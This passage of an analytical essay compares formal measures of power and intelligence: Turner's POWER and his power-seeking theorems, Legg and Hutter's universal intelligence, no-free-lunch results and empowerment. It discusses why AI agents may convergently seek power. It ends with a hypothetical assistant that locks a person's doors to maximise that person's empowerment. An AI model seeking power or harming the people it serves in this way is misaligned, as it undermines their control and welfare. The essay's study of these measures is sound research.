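In other environments, the discount rate γ can change the order. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first has more POWER if γ is close to 0, and the second has more if γ is close to 1. An agent's patience would normally count as part of what it wants, and calculating POWER requires specifying that patience even when the goal distribution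 is neutral about everything else.

### Why the choice has to come first

The kitchen has more POWER than the cupboard only because the robot chooses its policy after the reward function is known. Suppose the kitchen and the living room each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The better room gives 1 in three of the four equally likely combinations, so a robot that chooses its room to suit the goal gets 3/4 on average. If we averaged the reward functions first, each room would give 1/2, and the best policy for that average reward function would also get 1/2, no better than being in the cupboard.

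The same is true of a robot that ignores its goal. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix, using an agent that acts at random regardless of the reward function. If the rewards are independent and all come from the same distribution, the agent's score is the average reward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up, makes a similar distinction for decision rules that need not be optimal. It calls a rule "stubborn" if the rule picks option A whatever its setting. Another rule has a dial numbered 1 to 6, and picks A if the dial is at 1 and B otherwise. This second rule is retargetable because turning the dial can change its choice from A to B, even though the rule isn't trying to achieve anything.

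Being retargetable is therefore not enough for a high average, because the agent must also respond to the goal in the right way. A robot that reads its instructions backwards, for example, always settles in the worse of the two rooms. It responds to every change of goal, but with uniform rewards it averages only 1/3, less than a robot locked in the cupboard does.

### Where the goal went

POWER can be calculated without knowing the agent's goal, but it depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues' dead-end example applies to the house too. If the cupboard is the only place that ever gives a reward, it has the highest POWER. A less extreme distribution can also change the order. If the rewards for all the other places stay uniform, the cupboard has more POWER than the kitchen once its own reward averages more than 2/3.

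The kind of reward function also matters. Tarsney points out that theorems like those of Turner and colleagues assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, with each moment counted separately. This leaves out an agent that wants to visit the kitchen exactly once, unless each state's description records how often the agent has been there. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes, which can include whatever history the agent cares about. His framework therefore assumes less about goals. It still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he regards this as an assumption about rationality, not about what the agent wants.

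POWER also requires an assumption about the scale of each utility function, because rescaling one of them can change the result. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one that assigns a utility of 1 to being in the cupboard and another that assigns a utility of 1 to being in the kitchen. The cupboard and the kitchen both have a POWER of 1/2. If the first goal instead assigns a utility of 10 to the cupboard, the cupboard's POWER rises to 5 and the kitchen's stays at 1/2, even though an agent with either goal would behave exactly as before.

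We can avoid this by giving all reward functions the same range, for example by setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. This convention is reasonable, but it implies that fully achieving one goal is worth as much as fully achieving any other. Any average over goals needs some convention of this kind.

### Putting it to a vote

Turner and colleagues compare the POWER of different states without defending one goal distribution as the right one. They start with any distribution, consider every way of swapping which states get which rewards, and count how many of these permutations give one state more POWER than another.

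Suppose exactly two of the five places in the house pay 1 and the others pay 0. There are ten ways to choose the two places. With γ = 1/2, the hall and the kitchen compare as follows:

| Places that pay 1 | Number of ways | POWER of hall | POWER of kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and balcony | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall and cupboard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Balcony and cupboard | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Hall and one of kitchen or living room | 2 | 1 | 1 |
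| Balcony and one of kitchen or living room | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cupboard and one of kitchen or living room | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen and living room | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The kitchen wins by five votes to three, with two ties.

Turner and colleagues prove that the kitchen can't lose such a vote, whatever rewards we start with. From the hall, the robot can stay put or go back and forth. It can do the same from the kitchen, and it can also move next door and stay there. So if an assignment of rewards favours the hall, swapping the hall's reward with the kitchen's and the balcony's with the living room's gives one that favours the kitchen. Each vote for the hall therefore has its own matching vote for the kitchen. The result can still be a tie. If only one place has a reward, the hall wins when that place is the hall or the balcony, and the kitchen wins when it is the kitchen or the living room, so each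 gets two votes.

The voters can also be distributions over reward functions. If the rewards are independent and all come from the same distribution, swapping the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so there is only one voter and its vote settles the order. This is why the order in the worked example doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. Earlier versions of the theorems assumed independent rewards of this kind, partly to exclude what Turner calls "silly situations" in which only one state ever gives any reward. He had removed that assumption by July 2021.

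Votes between pairs of states may not give a majority for a complete ranking. Turner and colleagues note that the assignments that put the cupboard below the hall may not be the ones that put the hall below the kitchen. In the example above, the hall also beats the cupboard by five votes to three, but only two of the ten assignments put the cupboard below the hall and the hall below the kitchen. Those two reward the balcony and either the kitchen or the living room.

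A state can also have more POWER than another even though going to the other is optimal for most goals. POWER is an average, so large gains under some goals can outweigh smaller losses under many others. In another small environment in the paper, one state has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but when the agent is very patient, moving to the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe seeking POWER in such cases as a detour.

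### Should every permutation count equally?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical assessment of these theorems, explains that a claim about most reward functions here means a claim about most ways of permuting the rewards among the states. It is not obvious why each permutation should count equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others to be the goal that somebody specifies.

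In the house example, if there is a 60% chance that the owner rewards the hall and the balcony, the hall has more POWER than the kitchen in most of the cases we expect to meet, even though the kitchen has more POWER under most ways of attaching the rewards to the states. Counting those ways equally also assumes a kind of goal distribution, because it gives each of them the same weight.

Tarsney defends a similar symmetry as an expression of ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, he argues, we have no reason to think it more likely to assign a certain utility to one outcome than to another, so every permutation of a utility function should be equally likely. He also requires that no utility function be ruled out in advance. This is a good argument when we are ignorant. But AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues themselves say,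 and anyone who knows this isn't completely ignorant of the agent's goals. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify one of the permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner later became much more critical of this line of work. In May 2023 he added a note to his companion essay calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", although he still considered its narrow technical claims correct. He objected that the essay gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with rewards. If a trained system doesn't adopt its reward function as its goal, a distribution over reward functions is not a distribution over the goals it might have. This is a serious problem for predicting what goals AI systems will have, but a less serious one for measuring what someone could achieve from a given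 state, because that measure makes sense whether or not any real agent has the goals in the average.

Some evidence also suggests that a fairly arbitrary set of goals can be useful in practice. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a method that rewards an agent for doing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve various other goals. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, such as a factory robot breaking equipment that its designers forgot to mention. The agents behaved cautiously and still did their tasks even when the other goals were generated at random and contained no information about what the designers wanted. Random goals can work because a side effect such as a broken machine reduces the robot's ability to achieve many different goals, and a random selection has a good chance of including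 some of them. The experiments used small grid worlds and environments based on Conway's Game of Life, so they are only modest evidence about more realistic settings.

### What counts as one state

Which room is better for most goals also depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose our description of the cupboard also records which of four directions the robot is facing. The robot can turn to face any of them in one step, and each direction has its own independent reward between 0 and 1. The robot can now choose the best of four rewards, so the cupboard's POWER rises from 1/2 to 4/5, while the kitchen's is still 2/3. The cupboard also becomes the better room for most goals, because everything worth doing from the kitchen now has a counterpart in the cupboard.

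If we also record the direction in the kitchen and the living room, and the robot can reach all eight combinations in one step, the kitchen's POWER becomes 8/9 and the kitchen is ahead of the cupboard again, but the gap has shrunk. With a hundred directions, the cupboard scores 0.990 and the kitchen 0.995. So the numbers mean little on their own, and the order is reliable only if we describe all parts of the house at the same level of detail. There may be no obvious way to do that when we compare, say, a position in a chess game with a position in a company.

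An even more detailed description can make the differences in POWER disappear. Suppose each state includes a log of every button the robot has pressed, including buttons that did nothing. If the robot always has the same number of buttons, its possible futures branch in the same way from every state, and no two histories lead to the same state. With independent rewards for all of these states, the cupboard and the kitchen have equal POWER, although the house hasn't changed.

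One could object that these goals are very strange, since hardly anyone cares which useless buttons a robot pressed in a cupboard, and that the original order returns if we consider only goals that ignore the log. I think this is right about the goals people actually have, but it selects goals by their content, and the vote was supposed to work for any rewards at all. One could also say that the list of states depends on how a given AI system represents its surroundings. That would fix the list for one system, but two systems with different representations could then have different POWER in the same room.

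*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which develops a measure of human power for AI systems to promote, responds to the problem by avoiding goals that consist of a single state. It argues that such goals are too specific in complex environments and work poorly when somebody makes the model of the world more detailed. A broader goal, such as having the robot anywhere in the kitchen, stays the same however many directions we distinguish. Somebody then has to decide which broad goals to include.

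### Alternatives to a plain average

A person's chances of achieving the goals on a list can be combined in several ways. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms for doing so. It starts from the person's effective ability to attain each goal, a number from 0 to 1. This avoids the problem of scale, because no goal can count for more just by having larger utilities.

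One axiom, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how the abilities are distributed, not on which goals they belong to. Another requires that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining leave their power unchanged. A plain average over goals violates the second axiom. Someone who can attain three out of four goals for certain has an average of 0.75, and adding an unattainable fifth lowers it to 0.6. The paper's measure gives log₂ k bits to a person who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one, so this person has 1.58 bits with or without the fifth goal.

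A third axiom favours reliability. If one person has a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 10% chance of attaining another, and a second person has a 50% chance of attaining each, their average chances are the same, but under the axiom the first person has more power. One way to get this result is to square the chances before adding them, which gives 0.82 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. The axiom is a substantive judgement, and one could reasonably prefer the second person's position if it mattered that no goal was nearly hopeless.

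The axioms also require the power of two independent situations to add up when each goal combines one goal from each, much as Yudkowsky's bits add up across separate problems. The choice of goals matters just as much after taking the logarithm. If we replace the goal of having tea with two goals, tea in the red cup and tea in the blue cup, someone who could only have tea goes from zero bits to one. Neutrality requires treating all the listed goals alike, but it doesn't determine whether the two cups should count as one goal or two.

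### Agents that don't know the best policy

POWER assumes optimal play and ignores the agent's skill, so it gives odd results when no one could find the best policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery in their Appendix C. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win.

A generalization of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the policy that the agent would actually use, which is informally the best one it knows about. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns this policy. The rest of the calculation is similar. Standard POWER is the special case in which pol always returns an optimal policy.

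The example has an enormous number of actions. From the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two that lead to the third and fourth states.

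With uniform rewards, the right side has a standard POWER of 3/4, because it offers three final states, and the left side has 2/3. An agent that doesn't know the rare actions can reach only one final state on the right, so for this agent the right side's POWER falls to 1/2, while the left side's stays at 2/3. The right side therefore has more POWER than the left under optimal play, but less for this agent.

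The same definition can compare agents if we keep the starting state fixed and change pol. For a patient agent at the start, uniform rewards give these scores:

| What the agent knows | What it gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | An average reward | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | The best of three final states | 3/4 |
| Everything | The best of five final states | 5/6 |

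These scores differ only because of the agent, since the situation is the same in all three rows. This measure is much closer than standard POWER to what people usually mean by skill, but it requires more information. To calculate it, we have to know what the agent would do under every reward function in the distribution, including goals it has never had. For a retargetable agent, we can find out by changing its goal and watching what it does. For a robot that can only tidy, either pol returns the tidying policy for every reward function, or we have to imagine rebuilding the robot for each new goal and decide how much we can change before it becomes a different robot.

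## The view that capability is average performance over many tasks

Comparing agents by POWER requires knowing what each would do under goals it has never had. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by keeping the agent fixed, placing it in many environments that reward different things, and averaging the rewards it collects.

### The formula

Their measure, called universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

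Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's inner workings don't matter, so π could be a program, an enormous table of answers or a person pressing keys.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent has two actions, up and down, and the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's last action differed from the one before. The earliest possible reward comes in the third cycle, so an agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 in total. An agent that acts at random receives half of that on average, and one that always chooses up receives nothing.

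E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter use this limit instead of a discount rate because they wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for every degree of patience. The timing of the rewards in each environment therefore determines the value of waiting. In another example, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent then slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles, but an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to climb.

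K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string almost never has a short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 30.

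Deep Blue gets a very low score because its one game has only a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which actions paid off after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can calculate K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Legg and Hutter's definition to describe a continuum of intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence to AIXI.

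### Where the goal comes from

Nothing in the formula represents what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter write that the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", because the environment determines when rewards arrive. They acknowledge that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the environment's state, but they include this system in the environment for simplicity.

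*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) evaluates an agent with a utility function over the histories of its environment, and describes this function as "external to the agent and its environment". The function defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. The agent may contain a representation of it, but doesn't need one.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and drops each letter into a bin. The utility function rewards accurate sorting and penalises rejected letters and jams. They treat deadlines mainly as part of the utility function, because a deadline is the time after which an action no longer affects utility. Changing the deadline can therefore change which program is best for the same machine. Suppose the sorter can use one of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities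 of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The 7-second procedure is best if the deadline is 8 seconds, but the 5-second one is best if the deadline is 6 seconds.

Russell and Subramanian also average over environments, weighting each by its probability, so their formula has the same form as Legg and Hutter's. In Russell and Subramanian's version, a designer chooses the utility function and the probabilities for a particular problem, whereas Legg and Hutter want one set of tasks and weights for all agents.

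Some researchers consider having a goal part of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, list motivation as one of the four components of intelligence and argue that an agent must rank what it perceives as good or bad for a given goal. But the goal can come from someone else. In their thought experiment, a person gives an AI agent arbitrary goals in conversation, and the agent works out how to achieve them.

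An agent's score reflects its ability only if the agent pursues the goal being scored, whoever supplies that goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a twin of AIXI that minimises expected reward. The twin gets the lowest possible score, although Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. In the environment that rewards alternating, the twin has to discover the same pattern as AIXI to avoid the reward. The two agents predict and plan equally well but have opposite goals. We can therefore measure an agent's universal intelligence without knowing what it wants, but the measure underrates any agent that doesn't want reward.

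### The case for averaging

An agent that does well in nearly all environments is capable in a sense that doesn't depend on any single goal. If we don't yet know what we will want from an agent, we should look for this breadth. Legg and Hutter argue that a high score on their measure implies good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones. They write that such an agent would be very powerful, whether or not we call this intelligence.

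The three tidying robots from the beginning illustrate the advantage. Suppose we choose one of the eight possible instructions at random and reward a robot if all three objects end up where the instruction says. The accurate robot and the less accurate one do equally well under every instruction, so their averages are their earlier scores of 0.729 and 0.216. The third robot, which nearly always tidies whatever the instruction, scores exactly 1/8, because any arrangement it produces matches a randomly chosen instruction one time in eight. The average separates the robots by skill without favouring any arrangement of the room. The ranking is also fairly robust, since the third robot overtakes the accurate one only if the instruction to tidy everything has more than about 75% of the weight.

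Closer comparisons are more sensitive. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another, while agent B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the first task has weight w, then A leads when

0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.4.

| Weight on the first task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.62 |

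The scores on the two tasks don't determine which row to use. Legg and Hutter's rule for setting weights does, but its result here depends on small differences in program length. If these are the only tasks and their shortest programs are equally long, each task has half the weight and A leads. If the first task's shortest program is one bit longer, that task's weight drops to a third and B leads. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that performance in different environments can be meaningfully compared and combined into a single number.

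### Why not count every task equally?

Equal weights, which might seem the most neutral choice, make all agents equal over a sufficiently complete set of tasks. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which look for a good solution by trying candidates one after another. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) gives its basic assumptions: there are finitely many candidates, each has one of finitely many values, and every possible way of assigning values to candidates counts equally. Under these assumptions, all search algorithms have the same average performance.

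Suppose each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher may open two drawers and succeeds if it finds at least one coin. Opening the left drawer and then the middle one fails only if both are empty, so it succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second drawer according to what was in the first doesn't help, because whatever the first drawer held, each of the others has a coin in half of the remaining arrangements. Every searcher that opens two different drawers therefore succeeds three quarters of the time.

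Equal weights didn't have this effect on the tidying robots because the instruction always specified what would earn the reward. To remove this advantage, we can include every possible rule connecting instructions to rewards, such as one that rewards a messy floor when the instruction is to tidy up. If all these rules count equally, the instruction carries no information about the target, and all three robots have a 1/8 chance of success on any one evening. The accurate robot's skill depends partly on assuming that instructions have their usual meaning, and with equal weights that assumption is wrong as often as it is right.

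*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that any algorithm that does well on some problems must do correspondingly badly on the rest. For example, when searching for the highest point, an algorithm that moves downhill beats one that moves uphill on as many problems as it loses to it. The paper adds that if an algorithm does better than another under some ways of weighting the problems, it does correspondingly worse under the others. We therefore can't get neutral weights by averaging over all possible weights.

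Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain when the theorem holds. For a finite set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which candidates have which values in any problem gives a problem that is also in the set. "Exactly one of the three drawers has a coin" describes such a set, and anyone who opens two drawers finds the coin two thirds of the time. If we also know that the right-hand drawer is empty, the set is no longer closed. A searcher that opens the left and middle drawers always succeeds, while one that opens the left and right drawers succeeds half the time.

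Few sets are closed under permutation. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements of the three drawers, only 15 are closed, and the proportion becomes negligible for larger problems. Igel and Toussaint also report that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to be closed. So the theorem is no reason to doubt that some agents are better than others at the tasks we care about.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because they don't weight all environments equally. They couldn't weight them equally, since there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many separate environments. This answers the objection that universal intelligence is impossible, but they still need a reason for the unequal weights they chose.

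### The argument from simplicity

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They consider an intelligence test where the task is to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The usual answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Weighting environments by simplicity similarly rewards agents that expect simple patterns to continue.

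Legg and Hutter value this kind of reasoning even when it leads to disaster. In another example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering yes earns the note in each of the first twelve rounds, so an intelligent player says yes in the thirteenth. But in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows, and want a test that rewards such answers on average.

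*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends simplicity weights as a weak assumption. If we give equal weight to every possible assignment of values to candidates, nearly all the weight goes to assignments that are almost random, from which nobody could learn anything. If we instead suppose that a computer program generated the problem and treat all programs alike, structured problems get most of the weight. The paper maintains that this doesn't favour any particular class of problems. But the first option treats all assignments alike and the second treats all programs alike, and they give very different results. We can't use equal treatment to decide between them, just as we couldn't use it to decide whether the robot in the cupboard was in one state or four.

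*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the mathematical definition.

Including the goal in the environment creates a further difficulty. The program that describes an environment has to specify when it gives rewards, so simple goals get more weight than complex ones. Suppose two tasks take place in the same room under the same physical laws, but the rule for giving rewards takes 50 more bits to describe in one than in the other. The task with the longer rule then gets about a quadrillionth of the other's weight. Occam's razor is a reason to expect the world to follow simple laws, but it is much less clearly a reason to care more about success at simple goals. The tasks people give to machines, such as reading handwritten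 addresses, are also far from the simplest, which counts against defending the weights as a forecast of the goals an agent is likely to face.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language, so a task that is simple on one reference machine may be complicated on another. However, a standard result is that switching machines never requires a program to grow by more than a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can still change, but expect the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small if the machines are simple.

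Leike and Hutter investigate how large the effect could be with no restriction on the choice of machine. They allow a slightly wider class of environments and discount later rewards, but otherwise use the same measure. They require only that every environment has a positive weight and that the weights sum to at most 1.

This leaves enough freedom for one environment to decide almost the whole score. In one possible environment, an agent gets the maximum reward forever if its first action is to choose the left button, and nothing forever if it chooses the right button. We can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the other 0.1% among all environments in the original proportions. An agent that starts with the left button then scores more than 0.999 even if it never does anything useful again, while one that starts with the right button scores less than 0.001, however well it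 does everywhere else.

With constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter prove the following results, in which "almost" means as close as we like:

- For any weights in the test, there are other weights that make AIXI score almost the minimum if it uses them as its beliefs about the world.
- For any weights that AIXI uses as its beliefs, there are test weights under which it scores almost 0, while the best possible score is almost 1.
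- For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there are test weights under which it scores almost the maximum.
- If only a fixed, finite number of steps counts, there are weights under which all agents score the same.

The first result depends on AIXI initially believing that any departure from a particular policy will probably bring zero reward forever. As long as it expects that policy to earn more than some modest threshold, it never tries anything else, so it never discovers its mistake. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, a translator of about ten bits is enough to run the original machine's programs on the machine rigged to produce these beliefs. A guarantee that programs grow by no more than a few bits therefore gives little protection against this result.

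The results concern machines chosen to cause trouble, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines behind the first and last results as unnatural. An ordinary programming language wouldn't do anything so extreme. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt tried to derive a unique set of weights for universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

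*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats bad starting beliefs as a problem for AIXI, and notes that extra exploration can help it behave well in the long run. Exploring more may let AIXI recover from its mistaken beliefs, but whoever measures its capability still has to decide how much each environment counts.

Pareto optimality compares agents without weighting environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal if the set includes all computable environments. If a brilliant agent and a foolish one behave differently, at some point they act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the foolish agent's action, and no reward if it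 takes any other. The foolish agent does better there, so the brilliant agent doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Over all computable environments, then, we can't rank any agent above another without weighing some environments against others. The agents' averages may still differ, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem implies that they are equal.

### Are the weights a preference?

Weighting tasks is different from ranking outcomes, and average performance can distinguish agents by skill even when the weights don't favour any outcome. Suppose every environment has a twin with high and low rewards swapped and equal weight. Someone who added up these rewards as a preference would be indifferent between all outcomes, because every gain in one environment would be a loss in its twin. An agent that ignores its rewards averages exactly 1/2, since it behaves the same way in both environments,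 but an agent that responds to rewards can score well in both.

The weights determine how much of one ability makes up for a lack of another, and whether they are neutral depends on where they come from. Suppose agents A and B are mail sorters, and the two tasks are reading printed and handwritten addresses. If 70% of the letters at a post office are printed, A averages 0.78 and B averages 0.63. If only 30% are printed, A averages 0.62 and B averages 0.67. These weights describe the scope of the job, because anyone can count the letters, whatever they think of handwriting. The weights would express a preference if the manager changed them because he thought losing a handwritten letter was worse than losing a printed one. Nobody has a record of how often each computable environment occurs, so weights for all computable environments can't be found by counting.

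Even with agreed weights, each task still needs a standard of success. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) defines a system's "adaptive reach" as its average probability of success over a chosen distribution of environments, where success means staying viable or achieving the relevant goal. For an organism the standard may be survival, and for a machine it may be a goal somebody else specified. Physics can't supply the standard, so he treats it as a parameter. He calls this normativity "unavoidable" and adds that other definitions based on behaviour also depend on a choice of tasks, rewards or prior assumptions. He is right about any measure that counts successes, since successes can't be counted without a standard.

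Djordjevic also wants to measure how much of a system's stored information is useful. In his toy example, an agent observes two independent random bits, and the first determines which action keeps it safe. One agent stores only the first bit, another stores both, and a third stores only the second. He counts information as useful only if it is about something that matters for the goal, so the agents have 1, 1 and 0 useful bits. The next table also shows what happens if the agents' memories stay the same but the second bit determines the safe action.

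| What the agent stores | Useful bits if the first bit matters | Useful bits if the second bit matters |
|---|---|---|
| First bit only | 1 | 0 |
| Both bits | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit only | 0 | 1 |

The first and third agents swap places, although neither has changed. In Djordjevic's own calculation, the agent that memorises both bits is less efficient than the one that stores only the first, because it uses more energy to acquire the same single useful bit. But if each standard of success has half the weight, the agent that memorises both has 1 useful bit on average, and the other two have half a bit each. Whether its extra memory is wasted or makes it more versatile therefore depends on which goals count.

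## The view that power can be measured with no goal at all

Empowerment measures only how much an agent can change its environment, so it needs no standard of success. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, basing it on channel capacity, a quantity engineers use to describe telephone lines and radio links.

They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions, and the state of the world n steps later comes out at the other end. The more reliably someone could work out the actions from that final state alone, the more information the channel carries. The empowerment of a state s is

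E(s) = maximum over p of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the state n steps later, and p is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum of I over p is the channel capacity.

Suppose a robot has four buttons, and each takes it to a different room without fail. If it presses a button at random, we have 2 bits of uncertainty about which room it will reach, and learning which button it pressed removes all of it. The robot's empowerment is therefore 2 bits. Four more buttons that duplicate the first four would leave the figure at 2 bits, because they add no new effects. Noise lowers it:

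| What the four buttons do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each leads to its own room for certain | 2 bits |
| Two lead to their own rooms, and the other two both lead at random to the kitchen or the hall | 1.58 bits |
| Each leads to its own room 90% of the time, and otherwise to one of the other three at random | 1.37 bits |
| Two lead at random to the kitchen or the hall, and two at random to the bedroom or the bathroom | 1 bit |
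| All four lead to a random room | 0 bits |

In the second row, two of the buttons now do the same thing, so the robot has three distinguishable choices, and log₂ 3 is 1.58.

### The case for leaving rewards out

This formula contains no reward, utility function or goal distribution, so rescaling a utility function can't change the score. To calculate it, we need only the available actions and the probabilities of their outcomes. A robot built to tidy and a robot built to make a mess get the same score if they have the same controls in the same room. A locked cupboard that holds the only reward has the highest POWER in the house but zero empowerment.

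The measure also applies when the goal is unknown or doesn't exist yet. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe several projects in which an AI assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, or a stand-in for it. Such an assistant doesn't have to work out the person's goal, which is often the hardest part of helping.

### Two houses with the same empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue in Appendix A of their paper on POWER that empowerment measures power incorrectly in some simple environments. Their first objection is that it depends on a chosen number of steps, n. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with three balconies and must alternate between stepping out onto one of them and coming back in. After an odd number of steps it can be on any of the three balconies, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits, but after an even number it is always in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore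 keeps alternating between these two values as n grows, although the robot starts in the same place each time.

Their second complaint is that looking only at the final state misses control over what happens on the way. We can picture their example as two houses. In the first, the left corridor leads to the study and the right corridor to the bedroom. In the second, both corridors lead to both rooms. After one step the robot can be in either corridor, and after two it can be in either room, where it then stays. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit in both houses for every n. But if the left corridor and the bedroom each hold a reward, only a robot in the second house can collect both. POWER is therefore higher at the entrance of the second house, at about 0.67 compared with 0.62 in the first, when γ = 1/2 and rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

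Turner and colleagues grant that changing the definition might handle such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that considers the whole path instead of its end, and lets the agent choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. In a world without chance, this version is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths the agent can produce. The first house offers two paths and the second four, so they now score 1 and 2 bits.

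Empowerment still depends on the length of the period over which it is measured. Suppose one robot can choose once among eight rooms and is then stuck, while another chooses between two doors at every step. The first has 3 bits over any period, and the second gains 1 bit per step. The first has more empowerment over two steps, they are equal over three, and the second has more after that. Choosing the period is much like choosing the discount rate in POWER, since both determine how much the distant future counts.

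### Control over things nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more troubling case, in which a robot assists a person who wants to be in one of four rooms. The person also has access to a board with seven switches that affect nothing else, and has three steps. The robot can follow a policy that keeps the switches working but blocks the doors, or one that opens the doors but freezes the switches.

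With the board, the person can flip any one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and stay there, or never enter one, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors and leave the person with the switches.

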